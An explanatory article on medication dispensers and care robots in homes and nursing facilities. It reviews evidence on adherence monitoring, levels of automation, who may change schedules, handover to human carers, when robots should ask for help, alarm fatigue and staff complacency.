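Šilhán, Hýža and colleagues (2025), in *The use of combined remote electronic monitoring and blood concentrations of antipsychotics*, gave 55 outpatients with schizophrenia an electronic dispenser for a week and measured antipsychotic levels in their blood before and after. Fifty-one patients opened the right compartment on time for at least 80% of their doses. Among these 51, the drug level stayed within 30% of its starting value in 38, rose by more than 30% in nine and fell by more than 30% in four.

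The four falls in drug level are what one would expect if patients opened the compartment but did not swallow the tablet. Diet, smoking and the exact hour of the last dose can also change the level, so the study does not prove that any one patient did this. The nine rises may mean that some patients had been skipping doses before they got the dispenser. The log could also understate how many doses patients took, since levels were steady in three of the four patients who opened the dispenser too seldom. They may have taken their tablets outside the four-hour window that counted as on time.

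All of these patients were under 66, none had dementia, and they knew that the dispenser was recording them. The gap between dispenser openings and doses taken would probably be wider for a confused patient who drops tablets in the bed. The doctors missed nearly all of the patients who failed the dispenser test or the blood test, rating 16 of the 17 as taking their medicine.

Filming patients ought to help confirm that they take their medication. *A Comprehensive Self-Medication Management System to Reduce Medication Errors* (Basapur, Gellman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test, run with the manufacturer, of the HiDO dispenser, which reads coded bottle caps, checks the patient's face and records video as the patient takes the tablet. Thirty-five people with mild cognitive impairment or early dementia came to a Chicago clinic with their carers, and every pair got the device to dispense at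 least once. But it dispensed vitamin C, which the patients only pretended to take, so the sessions could not show whether the cameras can distinguish a swallowed tablet from one held under the tongue.

Gaps in a log need the same caution. *Medication Dispensing Patterns Among Individuals With Serious Mental Illness*, a study of dispensers in supervised housing, excluded any run of 14 or more missed doses because the resident was probably in hospital, on holiday or on a different form of medicine. A useful record has separate entries for facts such as "compartment opened at 08:04", "Anna saw him swallow it at 08:06" and "in hospital since Monday". If nobody watched, the entry for swallowing should read "not known".

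### What trials of home dispensers show

The trials give dispensers modest support. Salmensuu, Hyttinen-Huotari and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review of Effects of Medication Dispenser Use by Home-Dwelling Older Adults*, examined 25 studies, 11 of them randomised, and found no strong evidence of benefit for any outcome. They rated the evidence as moderate for blood pressure and for HbA1c, a blood measure of sugar control over recent months. The review counts sachets and cards that a pharmacy fills in advance as dispensers, so a seller cannot fairly cite it as evidence for robots. There is even less evidence for machine learning, because only 2 of the 19 randomised trials in *Digital and artificial intelligence-assisted medication management for older adults with chronic diseases* tested it.

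Automation probably won't remove all of a family's medication work. In one study that Salmensuu and colleagues reviewed, automated dispensers gave carers more tasks but did not make them feel more burdened. In another, carers of people with dementia reported feeling less overloaded with dispensers. Six people left a third study because they felt too closely monitored.

*Effect of robot for medication management on home care professionals' use*, a non-randomised trial, reports the largest change in staff work. Home care staff made 878 visits to 64 clients in five days before the clients received a medication robot, and 66 visits in five days two months later. Visits hardly changed in a comparison group without robots. With the robot, staff stopped filling pill boxes and giving tablets, and instead spent their time ordering medicines, loading the robot, monitoring the drugs' effects and teaching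 clients.

Mean working time on medication rose in the same period from 6.49 to 16.74 minutes. If that is time per visit, the total still fell, from about 95 hours to about 18. If it is time per client per day, the total more than doubled. A manager would need to know which it is before using this trial to justify cutting posts. Clients also lost 812 visits in five days at which somebody would have seen them.

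### Confirmation, undo or full automation

Liqian You and Jianlong Zhou, of the University of Technology Sydney, studied how much control people want to keep. For *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support*, they built a prototype that recognises a medicine container and logs the dose. It had three versions:

- *Confirmation required*: the user starts the recognition, checks the result and confirms it before the system logs anything.
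- *Automatic logging with undo*: the user starts the recognition, the system logs the dose at once, and the user can reverse the entry.
- *Fully automatic*: the system recognises the container and logs the dose by itself, with no routine confirmation or undo.

With each version, participants took a medicine on time, responded to a reminder about a late or missed dose, and picked up a wrong container, which set off a warning. The containers were empty or held placebos. Of the 53 people recruited, 32 completed all three versions. Seventeen ranked undo first, 12 ranked confirmation first and 3 ranked full automation first.

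| Average score out of 5 | Confirmation | Undo | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and reliance (27 people) | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 |
| Autonomy and control (27 people) | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Safety and reassurance (32 people) | 4.22 | 4.09 | 3.22 |
| Overall satisfaction (32 people) | 4.06 | 4.31 | 3.22 |
| Interruption (32 people; higher means more) | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 |

People clearly liked full automation least, even though it interrupted them least. The choice between confirmation and undo is much less clear, because none of the differences between those two versions in the table was statistically significant. Trust varied little across the three versions. The trust score also combines several things, including whether people would double-check the system before acting, and a wary user would say yes to that as readily as a trusting one.

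These ratings measure how safe people felt. The researchers kept the recognition process the same throughout and did not compare how many wrong doses each version would let through. Participants also seem to have answered partly from a general impression. When asked whether they could confirm decisions before the system carried them out, they rated the undo version 4.21 and the confirmation version 3.96, although only the confirmation version let them do so.

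The undo button is also limited to reversing log entries, which matters more at a bedside than in a laboratory. Once a patient has swallowed the wrong tablet, the button can only correct the record.

### When the robot should act, ask or refuse

You and Zhou propose a rule based on how routine an action is and how serious a mistake would be. For a routine action, the system acts and makes clear what it did if a mistake would do little harm, or offers immediate undo or review if a mistake could be serious. For an unusual action where a mistake would do little harm, it acts and explains itself or lets the user review the result. If a mistake in an unusual action could be serious, the system must get explicit confirmation before acting. They derived the rule from earlier work on human control of machines and used it to design their tasks, so their experiment illustrates the rule more than it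 tests it.

Applied to a care robot, the rule works well for three of these four cases and needs strengthening in the last.

| Case | Routine? | Harm if wrong | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder at the scheduled hour | Yes | Usually small if the patient can check first | Act: give the reminder and show the drug and hour |
| Log entry | Yes | Can be severe | Act: log the opening, and let a carer correct the entry |
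| Changed dose | No | Severe | Ask: wait until an authorised person confirms the change |
| Wrong drug in the patient's hand or the drawer | No | Severe | Refuse: keep the drug locked if possible, warn the patient and call a carer |

The robot should give reminders on its own only while the patient can check them. Many people follow a reminder even when it is wrong, so for drugs such as insulin, where a double dose is dangerous, the robot should ask a carer before it prompts the patient.

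Participants disagreed about routine logging. Eighteen said it was suitable for full automation, and 18 said it should require confirmation. Both views make sense, because logging is dull work but other carers act on the entries. A dose wrongly logged as taken leads a carer to withhold medication the patient still needs, and a dose wrongly logged as missed leads the carer to give it twice.

The strongest measure in the rule is asking the patient to confirm, which is too weak for a wrong drug because a tired or confused patient may press "yes" to make the warning stop. If the robot refused instead, it would also block some correct medicines, because recognition software makes mistakes. Suppose a patient picks up the wrong container 5 times in 1,000 doses, and the software catches 95% of wrong containers but also rejects 2% of right ones. The robot would stop about 5 wrong doses and hold up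 about 20 correct ones.

With these assumed figures, four warnings in five would be false. A patient who has learned this will override the next one, which is a reason to let someone else control the override. At four doses a day, a carer would have to come and read a label because of a false alarm about once every 12 or 13 days, which is manageable if the carer is close by. If help is two hours away, delaying an epilepsy drug may be more dangerous than overriding the warning, and the prescriber should decide beforehand what to do in that case.

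### When confirming is itself the burden

The strongest objection to frequent confirmation requests comes from interviews with 11 older adults in the Sydney study. Five preferred full automation, three preferred undo and three preferred confirmation. By contrast, only 3 of the 32 people who ranked the versions put full automation first, so at least two of the five were either not among those 32 or ranked the versions differently. People with poor memory, weak sight, a hand tremor or trouble with small buttons described each confirmation as one more task. A confirmation prompt that patients cannot read or press does not make them safer, and it may lead them to stop using the device.

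Three of the five, however, still wanted the final say on matters such as prescription changes, a possibly wrong medicine or sharing their data. Of the other two, one found small screens and repeated confirmations difficult and liked that family could monitor the records, and the other felt uncertain when the device did not clearly repeat what it had recorded. A home can lighten the burden by no longer requiring confirmation of ordinary log entries and by making the few remaining questions easy to hear, see and answer. The device should still say aloud what it has recorded, even when no confirmation is needed.

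The three who preferred confirmation worried mainly about continuous recording and data leaving the house. One wanted a physical switch to take the device offline. A carer who needs to see the record remotely has to agree on this with the patient before installation.

### When the patient cannot confirm

Some patients cannot answer even a simple question reliably. For them, easier buttons will not help, and the home has to choose another arrangement.

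A carer can confirm each dose before the device releases it. She checks the patient, drug, amount and time against the current prescription, either in the room or through a camera that shows both the tablets and the patient's face. If she only has to answer a phone message reading "Release?", she may approve it from habit. Confirming every dose also requires somebody to be free each time. A device can instead alert a relative after a missed dose, which can prompt a late dose but cannot prevent a wrong one. *Improved Medication Adherence of an Elderly Diabetic Patient at a Dwelling Home* (Suzuki, Takahashi and Tofukuji, 2024) describes a 71-year-old woman's use of Fookkun, a Japanese dispenser, for about six months. When a dose is missed, Fookkun alerts a designated contact, such as a son or daughter.

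Alternatively, the device can stay locked until a carer arrives. This suits drugs for which an extra dose is more dangerous than a late one. For drugs that the patient cannot safely miss, the arrangements for handing over to a human carer need to include a deadline for the carer to arrive and a second person to call if the carer does not.

In the most cautious arrangement, the robot only fetches water or a closed container, and a carer identifies the medicine, gives it and watches the patient swallow. The container needs a lock if the robot might leave it beside someone who is confused. This arrangement only saves the carer some walking, but nobody has to rely on the robot for decisions about drugs.

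The man in the nursing home who is unable to move after his stroke cannot reach a compartment, so a carer has to give him the tablet. The robot should remind the carer, because a spoken prompt to the patient would only tell him that he is due a medicine he cannot take without help.

### Who may change the schedule

All these checks compare the medicine with the schedule, so none of them can catch an error in the schedule. The robot in the Uppsala video took its schedule from a shared family account, and a shared login makes it impossible to tell afterwards who changed what. Each person needs a separate login, with permissions that match what that person is entitled to decide.

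| Person | May change | May not change |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriber | Drug, dose, hours, stop date | Another person's log entries |
| Pharmacist or authorised nurse | The robot's schedule, to match a prescription | The dose without a prescription |
| Carer on duty | A delay within limits the prescriber has set; corrections to the log, with a reason | Drug or dose |
| Patient | Volume, language, wording of prompts; he may always refuse a dose | Drug or dose in the robot's settings |
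| Relative | Usually nothing; may read the record if the patient agrees | Schedule |
| Maker's technician | Software and hardware | Schedule |

The Sydney prototype let carers view intake records and summaries without altering them, which sets a precedent for giving relatives read-only access. In a private household, a relative may be the only carer and will then need the carer's rights as well, but should still be unable to change a dose on their own.

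A robot that converses with patients also should not change the medication schedule based on what they say. In the experiment by Gangaraju and colleagues, Pepper's replies came from GPT-4o, a language model that interprets what the user says. If a patient tells such a robot that his doctor wants him to take two tablets from now on, he may be right, or he may be remembering an instruction from last year. The robot should pass the remark to a nurse. A person should also check any new weight from a lifting robot.

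Each change needs an entry showing the old value, the new value, who made the change, when and why, and the prescription behind it. People should be able to add corrections but not delete entries. Software can block a changed dose until a second authorised person has compared it with the prescription. If that person sees only the new dose, they can judge whether it is plausible but may miss that it is ten times yesterday's.

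The people at the bedside also have to see the change. For the first few days, the robot can show it beside the dose: "One tablet since Tuesday, previously two. Changed by the pharmacist." A carer who does not know about the new prescription then has a reason to ring before giving the tablet. The screen should also show when the robot last received the schedule, because a cancelled dose can still appear as current if the internet connection is lost.

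Updating a prescription in the robot's software does not change the tablets already loaded. If a doctor halves a dose on the fifth day of a two-week roll, nine days of sachets still contain the old dose, and the robot will release them on time while its screen correctly shows the new one. The change is complete only when someone has removed those sachets, loaded the new ones and recorded both steps.

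## Handing over to a human carer

On the sixth day of that two-week roll, a woman opens her evening sachet and finds two tablets, although the robot's screen shows one. She asks the robot why. The sachet is out of date, and the robot can't look up anything that would explain the difference, so it has to fetch someone who can compare the tablets with the prescription.

### One call from start to finish

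Her question triggers the call. The robot stops prompting her, keeps its other compartments locked and asks her to leave the tablets on the tray. It then calls Anna, the carer responsible for her that evening, and tells the woman when to expect Anna. So that Anna can judge how quickly to come, the message gives the room, the woman's question, the drug and dose on the schedule, whether the woman has swallowed anything, and the time by which she needs the dose.

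Anna has one minute to accept the call and five minutes to arrive. If she misses either limit, the robot calls a second carer, and after another five minutes it calls the most senior person on duty. When Anna arrives, she checks the prescription, gives one tablet and removes the outdated sachets. She closes the call at the bedside by entering what she found and did. The robot adds the times of the question, each call and her arrival to her entry.

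The clock should keep running after Anna accepts, because carers who accept a call do not always come. Ali and Li (2020), in *Use of Notification and Communication Technology (Call Light Systems) in Nursing Homes*, watched staff respond to 201 calls from residents in a 300-bed home in New York State. In about 10% of cases, a carer asked the resident to wait, and about 3% of the time the carer forgot to come back. Staff in one unit forgot to cancel more than 16% of calls after responding, which could send a second carer to someone who had already been helped.

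That home expected staff to respond within five minutes, but they took nine on average and missed the target about half the time. Ali and Li chose the home partly because residents and families had complained about slow responses, so other homes may respond faster. Hospital nurses surveyed for *Perspectives of staff nurses of the reasons for and the nature of patient-initiated call lights* estimated their average response time at 3.4 to 3.7 minutes, but nobody timed them. A manager should time responses in the home before setting limits for a robot. If half the calls pass to a second carer, that carer may well be busy for the same reason as the first, especially before dinner, when Ali and Li recorded the longest waits.

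### What should start a call

The robot can measure some triggers itself, and the patient has to supply others. The limits below are starting points for a home to adjust.

| Trigger | Where it comes from | What the robot does meanwhile | When someone must be there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected force during a lift | Robot's sensors | Stops the movement, holds the load, sounds an alarm | At once, so a carer must already be in the room |
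| Label it cannot read | Robot's camera | Keeps the drug locked | Before the dose is late |
| Missed dose | Robot's log | Reminds once more, then locks the drug | Within the prescriber's limit for that drug |
| Refusal | Patient | Accepts it and stops prompting | As for a missed dose |
| Pain | Patient | Stops moving if stopping is safe | Five minutes; at once if the pain is severe or in the chest |
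| Question about a drug, or disagreement with the schedule | Patient | Holds the dose | Five minutes, or sooner if the dose is urgent |

A buyer should check that the robot has the sensor each trigger needs. The software that Wu and colleagues designed for robots that feed and groom people uses force readings, but substitutes zeros if the robot has no force sensor. On such a robot, a trigger set at 30 newtons would never go off, and the log would show zero force however hard the robot pressed.

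Quiet confusion and sudden illness are likely to trigger no response from the robot. A patient who became confused overnight may still answer "yes" and open the right compartment. Another may be drowsy from an infection but take his tablet on time. The robot's log would look normal for both. For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) interviewed people in a nursing home about a proposed robot that would walk residents to therapy. One therapist said that residents often stop on the way and say they feel dizzy. A robot could respond to those words, but many people don't mention it when they feel dizzy.

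More sensors might catch some of these cases, but it is safer for a carer to see each patient at fixed times, whether or not the robot has called.

### When the patient doubts the robot

A patient's doubt is evidence that something may be wrong. At the error rates assumed earlier, the robot is wrong in about one disagreement in 12. If it answered more persuasively, it would be wrong just as often, because its answer would rely on the same schedule as the prompt, but the patient would be more likely to give in even when he is right.

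If the robot called a carer for every disagreement, 120 prompts a day would lead to about 13 calls at those rates, and the patient would be mistaken in 12 of them. To reduce the number of calls, the robot can first tell the patient once what is on the schedule and when it last changed, and suggest that he look in his pill organiser. If he is still unsure, it should call a carer.

Persuasion can be appropriate in other tasks. Most of the groups Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed wanted the therapy robot to encourage a reluctant resident before accepting a refusal, and one therapist said that staff always try at least twice. The same therapist doubted that a robot could recognise when a second attempt was worthwhile. A resident who reluctantly goes to therapy can still leave, but with medicine, any second attempt should come from a person who has first checked the drug.

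### How a robot can tell when to ask

A robot can also call a carer because its software is uncertain. Many newer robots plan with a language model, a program trained to predict text, which can give high scores to wrong answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called KnowNo that uses past cases to correct for this.

Suppose a patient says "Pass me my drink" and there is water, juice and cold tea on the table. The model writes four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model might score the water 0.50, the juice 0.27, the tea 0.13, refilling the glass 0.06 and the unlisted option 0.04. The software keeps every option that scores at or above a set threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. With a threshold of 0.20, the water and the juice both remain, so the robot asks which one the patient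 wants.

To set the threshold, people collect *N* past situations and mark the right action in each. The software calculates an error score for each situation:

error score = 1 − the model's score for the right action

It sorts these from smallest to largest. If the robot may fail in a share ε of cases, the software picks the error score at position

*k* = (*N* + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.

With 400 situations and an allowed failure rate of 15%, *k* = 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If the 341st error score is 0.80, the threshold is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

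The guarantee comes from ranking the error scores. If a new situation comes from the same source as the other 400, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st lowest score is at least 341 in 401, just over 85%. When that happens, the right action is among the options the software keeps, and a person who answers correctly will pick it.

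That 85% is an average over all the sets of 400 situations that people might have collected, and an unlucky set gives less. Ren and colleagues therefore make the threshold stricter, aiming for about 89% so that they can be 99% sure of reaching 85% with the set they have.

The argument holds even with a poor model, but the robot then asks for help more often. On one set of kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, the robot needed help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM-2L and in 86% with GPT-3.5, which was tested without moving the robot.

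In the physical version of those tasks, people gave a wheeled robot ambiguous instructions, such as to put "the bowl" in the microwave when one bowl was plastic and the other metal. The robot chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time with help and 62% without. Even with help, it completed the task only 76% of the time, because the guarantee covers the choice of action, not whether the gripper holds on. In a longer task, sorting toy food by a person's preferences, the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. A carer who is interrupted that often may prefer to do the job herself.

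### When the guarantee fails

A 15% failure rate would be unacceptable for medicine, but a much lower one needs more data. To allow one failure in 1,000, the formula needs at least 999 past situations. With only 400, the cutoff would be the 401st error score out of 400, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every option and always ask for help. Marking 400 one-step situations took about an hour and a half, so marking 999 is feasible, but the situations would have to resemble what happens on the ward.

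The most dangerous failure occurs when the software keeps only one option and it is wrong, because the robot then acts without asking. The method also assumes that the robot has correctly identified the objects around it. If the camera misses a second bottle, neither the options nor the question will include it. Ren and colleagues also assume that the person answers truthfully and correctly. A patient who mixes up yes and no cannot do that reliably, so the robot should ask a carer instead.

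The guarantee can also fail when conditions on the ward change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses a similar threshold to limit false alarms when detecting a two-armed robot's failures, and warns that the limit does not strictly hold once sensors drift, parts wear or operators behave differently. Successive moments in a robot's work are also similar, so they are not independent cases.

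It is hard to predict how much damage a change will do. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of cases in which the right answer stayed on the list fell by less than 1% in some tasks and by more than 70% in others. Standard tests detected the change in all eight tasks but barely indicated which would fail badly. Models that depended heavily on a single input did worse. A label reader that relied mainly on the colour of the box could likewise fail when the pharmacy changed supplier.

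Even under matching conditions, a guarantee against missed problems can produce many needless calls for help. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) tested a threshold with such a guarantee on a robot arm in a toy kitchen, set to miss at most 20% of the steps where the robot needed help. The threshold caught 82% of these steps, within that limit, but only about a third of its calls were necessary. A small program trained on an expert's step-by-step judgements caught 78%, and 80% of its calls were necessary.

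In a separate timing test, that program first called for help at about the sixth step of a failing run, but made 0.7 needless calls per successful run. A version trained only on whether each run succeeded made 0.1 needless calls per successful run, but first called at about the eighth step of a failing one. That two-step delay could matter a great deal if the robot were holding a patient, but the second version would be better for fetching a magazine because it makes fewer needless calls.

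*To Ask or Not To Ask* (2024) describes a feeding robot that makes this trade-off by weighing the benefit of each question against the effort of answering it. The researchers estimated that effort from 89 online participants who answered a simulated robot's questions while doing another task. None had limited mobility, so the estimates may be too low for people who find every answer tiring.

### What twelve calls a day cost

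Suppose the robots in a home give 120 medication prompts a day, and 1% of these involve a real problem, such as a wrong tablet. The robots detect 90% of the problems and raise a false alarm on 9% of the other prompts. Each call takes a carer three minutes.

- Real problems: 120 × 0.01 = 1.2 a day, of which the robots detect 1.2 × 0.90 = 1.08.
- False alarms: 118.8 × 0.09 = 10.7 a day.
- Total: about 12 calls and 35 minutes of staff time a day.

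Only about one call in 11 is real, although the robots are right about more than 90% of prompts, because prompts without a problem are so much more common. Changing the threshold exchanges false alarms for missed problems. The detection and false alarm rates in this table are assumptions too:

| Setting | Problems detected | False alarm rate | Calls a day | Staff time a day | One missed problem every |
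|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive | 70% | 2% | 3 | 10 minutes | 3 days |
| Starting point | 90% | 9% | 12 | 35 minutes | 8 days |
| More sensitive | 98% | 25% | 31 | 93 minutes | 42 days |

Moving from the least sensitive setting to the middle one adds about 36 calls for each extra problem found, which takes under two hours of work. The next step adds about 199 calls, or ten hours, for each extra problem. That might be worthwhile for insulin but not for a vitamin tablet, so the threshold should depend on the drug.

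The most sensitive setting could leave more problems unsolved. If carers reach 95% of calls in time when there are 12 a day, they deal with 1.03 real problems a day. With 31 calls a day, they would have to reach about 87% in time to deal with as many. Whether they would manage that depends on how people respond to alarms that are usually false.

### How staff respond to frequent alarms

Alarm fatigue is a well-known problem in hospitals. After too many alarms that need no action, staff become less sensitive to them and respond late, wrongly or not at all. An adult in intensive care generates about 820 alarms a day, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, and *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets That Enhances Alarms* reports that fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms need action. Twelve calls from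 robots are few by comparison, but they may reach carers who already answer call bells, bed alarms and door alarms.

The best evidence on response times comes from video recordings in children's hospitals. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* followed 36 nurses for 210 hours. On the general ward, 99% of the alarms about patients' condition needed no action. Nurses outside the room took an estimated 7.7 minutes to respond if the patient had set off fewer than 30 needless alarms in the previous two hours, 11.5 minutes after 30 to 79, and 15.6 minutes after 80 or more. The sample was too small to rule out other causes, such as a heavier workload.

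A larger study suggests that workload slows nurses' responses. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) describes recordings of 100 children and 38 nurses, in which only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action. Nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, and those with more than two in 10.6 minutes. Needless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response times. This weakens the case for a short-term effect of false alarms, but a two-hour window cannot show how months of them affect a nurse's habits.

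The nurses also seem to have judged which alarms mattered. They took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for deadly heart rhythms, compared with 10.4 for others. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, they responded to alarms that needed action in under a minute on average. A carer can judge a robot's calls in this way only if the message describes the problem. In the smaller study, the text messages to nurses' phones gave only the room number and the word "monitor".

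Nurses responded more slowly when family members were in the room (11.7 minutes, compared with 6.3 when they were not), perhaps because they expected the family to speak up. Staff could come to rely on a robot at the bedside in the same way, though they would have less reason to.

Better training helps only a little. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of intensive care alarms that nurses silenced, ignored, switched off without investigating or answered late fell from 61% to 53% after they received a manual. Removing brief alarms could help more. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms from oxygen monitors lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. A medication robot can similarly photograph a label again before calling a carer, but a lifting robot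 that detects an unexpected force cannot delay its call.

### In the room, at a station or on a screen

The person who receives the call may be beside the patient, down the corridor or in another city.

| | Carer in the room | Nurse at a station | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can see | Face, breathing, skin, tubes and tablets | The message, and perhaps a camera picture | What the robot's cameras and microphones pick up |
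| Can do | Stop the robot, hold the patient, give or withhold medicine | Judge urgency, send someone or go | Talk to the patient; stop or steer the robot |
| Main weakness | Cannot leave to help anyone else | May be away from the station | Cannot touch the patient; depends on the network |
| Suitable calls | Lifting, turning, severe pain | Missed doses, questions about drugs | A robot that is lost or stuck with nobody in its grip |

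Lifting needs a carer in the room, because a remote operator may be too slow to catch a slip, as happened with AIREC's mannequin.

Calls sent to a nurses' station can go unnoticed. Ali and Li found stations unattended most of the time. In one home, staff had muted one console and covered another with a file. One system could show only a single room number, so a new call replaced the one before it. Pagers avoided some of these problems, but many staff muted them or left them at the station. A robot's calls should therefore go to a named person's device and stay on a list until someone closes them.

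Remote operators are attractive because one person can cover many homes, but calls from different homes can coincide. If an operator covers ten homes, with 12 three-minute calls a day from each, the calls take up six hours out of 24. If they arrive at random, about a quarter will come while the operator is busy. Medicine rounds make this worse by bunching calls together.

If the network fails, the robot cannot use it to report the failure, so the receiving system has to detect the lost connection. For example, the robot could send a short signal every 20 seconds, and the system could alert staff after a minute without one. The robot also needs a loud local alarm and, ideally, a wired connection to the ordinary call bell. Until the network returns, the robot should keep medicines locked while carers work from a printed list.

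Handing over is harder at night, because the only carer on a floor may be busy with someone else. Ali and Li saw that carers could not leave one resident to help another, and that some tasks, such as using a lifting machine, needed two carers. A robot should start a task that could need human help only after confirming that a particular person is free to come.

When nobody answers a call about a tablet, the robot keeps it locked away, goes on calling and follows the prescriber's instructions for a late dose, which may mean phoning an on-call nurse outside the building. If the patient may be in immediate danger, it calls the emergency services. It should never release a drug that is still in doubt just because the time limit has run out. A home that cannot guarantee that someone will answer at night should not leave the robot in charge of urgent medicines during those hours.

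### What the robot may tell staff

When a robot calls a carer, it passes on information about the patient, who may not want staff to know all of it. The carers whom Zhong and Schmiedel interviewed wanted the robot to report when it could not find a resident or when someone seemed unwell. Therapists wanted to hear about refusals, and both groups wanted reports on residents' condition before and after therapy. One resident, however, said that trusting the robot meant being sure it would keep anything he or she told it confidential.

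The carers agreed that conversations should be confidential, except for information about a resident's physical and mental condition. That exception could cover much of what a lonely person might say to a robot at night. Zhong and Schmiedel warn that residents could feel that staff were watching them through the robot. Only five residents gave interviews, so the study cannot show how common this worry is. But a patient who feels watched may stop mentioning pain or doubts about his tablets, the handover triggers that the robot most depends on him to report.

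The groups agreed on a compromise for refusals, in which the robot respects the resident's decision and tells staff about it. The same approach can work for medicine if the robot reports the event and leaves out the conversation. Anna needs to know that a patient refused his 8 pm tablet and whether he mentioned pain, a side effect or a wrong drug, but not what he said about his daughter. Before sending the report, the robot can say to him, "I'll let Anna know you don't want the tablet. May I tell her why?" If he says no, it still reports the refusal, and Anna can ask him herself.

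The robot must report some information to staff, such as signs of a stroke or an overdose, even if the patient objects. The home should explain these exceptions before the robot arrives, and repeat them in simple words to a patient who forgets. The full message should go only to the person responding, and a corridor display should show only the room and the urgency.

Cameras need stricter limits than messages, because they record everything in view. Zhong and Schmiedel describe earlier research in which medical staff and carers considered the case of an older person who asked a robot to stop filming in the bathroom, where it was watching for falls. The medical staff wanted to respect the request at once, while the carers thought they needed the pictures to do their job. The designers responded with software that can detect a fall from the movement of the person's joints without storing the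 camera images. A remote operator who needs to look at the patient still has to view the camera feed. The robot should announce this aloud and record who looked, when and why.

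## Keeping staff able to supervise the robot

A call for help protects the patient only if the carer who answers it can tell what has gone wrong and fix it. A carer beside a moving lift has to do this within a second or two, often without an alarm. She has to be watching the patient, know what the robot cannot sense, have the stop and the release within reach, and be free to refuse to use the robot that day. A home may meet all these conditions in the week of installation but unintentionally let most of them lapse within a year.

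### Watching a machine that is usually right

Automation complacency is the best-studied way staff lose the ability to supervise a robot. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire on how prone people are to complacency, summarises the experiments. Both experts and novices become complacent, and people miss more failures when the machine is very reliable, particularly if it does not explain its behaviour. In one experiment, people caught more failures as reliability fell, but they still caught fewer than people who did the task by hand.

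Telling staff to concentrate has limited effect. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a paper on aviation, several studies show that people cannot spend hours watching efficiently for rare, unpredictable events. A transfer lasts only minutes, which helps, but each carer will still rarely see a fault. If a lift goes wrong once in 500 transfers, a carer who does four transfers a shift and four shifts a week will see a fault about once every 31 weeks. By then she may be checking the "straps fastened" light instead of the straps themselves.

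*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that clinicians are least likely to catch a machine's errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several things at once, and their shift is ending. They are reportedly most inclined to stop looking for other evidence when the machine indicates that a case is normal. A green light on a lift similarly indicates that all is well, and the carer may be tired and busy during a late transfer back to bed.

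*An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* reports that medication automation reduced serious medication errors by 30–50%. It also reports that some studies found staff relying on a system's recommendations without checking them, but it gives no figures for this complacency. Complacency could cancel out the benefit, as an example with invented catch rates shows. If staff working by hand make 100 serious errors and catch 60 of them, the other 40 reach patients. If automation prevents 40 of the 100 errors and staff still catch 60% of the rest, 24 reach patients. If staff become complacent and catch only a third of the rest, 40 reach patients, as many as without automation. The published reductions may already reflect some lapses in checking. None of these works measured carers supervising a lifting robot, so a care home needs to test its own staff.

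### Skill that nobody practises

When the robot breaks down, carers go back to an ordinary hoist or a sliding board, and they may be out of practice. In a home with 20 carers and 40 transfers a day, the robot might be unavailable for 1% of transfers, each of which would need two carers. Each carer would then help with a transfer without the robot about once every 25 days, or every 50 days if they worked half the hours. These transfers would come when the robot had just failed and the patient was waiting.

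Some homes lack the fallback. A questionnaire survey of 311 Japanese care facilities by Yokoyama and colleagues, cited in *Issues in applications of nursing care robots*, found that 63.1% lacked sufficient manuals and only 52.1% had adopted sliding boards.

Staff cuts reduce carers' time to intervene and their practical ability to refuse to use a robot. *Nursing Robots Can Reduce Nursing Workload in General Adult Wards* predicts that robots will replace nurses in mechanical tasks such as dispensing medicine. If a manager removes a post because a lifting robot needs only one operator, the rules still allow the remaining carer to refuse to use it. But with nobody free to help her with the hoist, refusing means leaving the patient in bed, and she will probably stop refusing after a few such mornings.

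### One carer instead of two

Several lifting machines are sold mainly on the claim that one carer can now do a transfer that used to take two or more. Staff reports from Bruyère support this claim for ALTA. The evidence from nursing homes is weaker. *A rise-assisting robot extends life space and improves facial expressions*, a study of the Japanese transfer device Resyone, asked carers whether tasks that had needed two carers now needed one, and whether the physical burden had fallen. Agreement with both rose only slightly between the first and third phases of the study. In Munich, the intensive care robot still took an average of 1.9 nurses per session.

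The claim about strain has better support, though much of it is opinion. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2020 survey of more than 700 Japanese nursing home managers. About 88% agreed that transfer robots not worn by the carer reduce physical burden. Reducing strain also matters for supervision, because carers who leave with bad backs take their knowledge of the patients and the robot with them. In Korea, 62.9% of care workers for older people are 60 or over, and 15% of care workers reported musculoskeletal disorders in 2022, according to *Changes in Technology Acceptance of Smart Care Beds Among Long-Term Care Workers*.

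These studies didn't count the problems that a second carer would have noticed, so we can only estimate how many are missed without one. If one carer notices 80% of problems and a second, watching independently, notices 80% of the rest, together they notice 96%. A carer working alone would miss five times as many problems as the pair. But two people at a bedside are rarely independent. If each assumes that the other has checked the catheter, the second may catch only a quarter of what the first misses, and together they would notice 85%.

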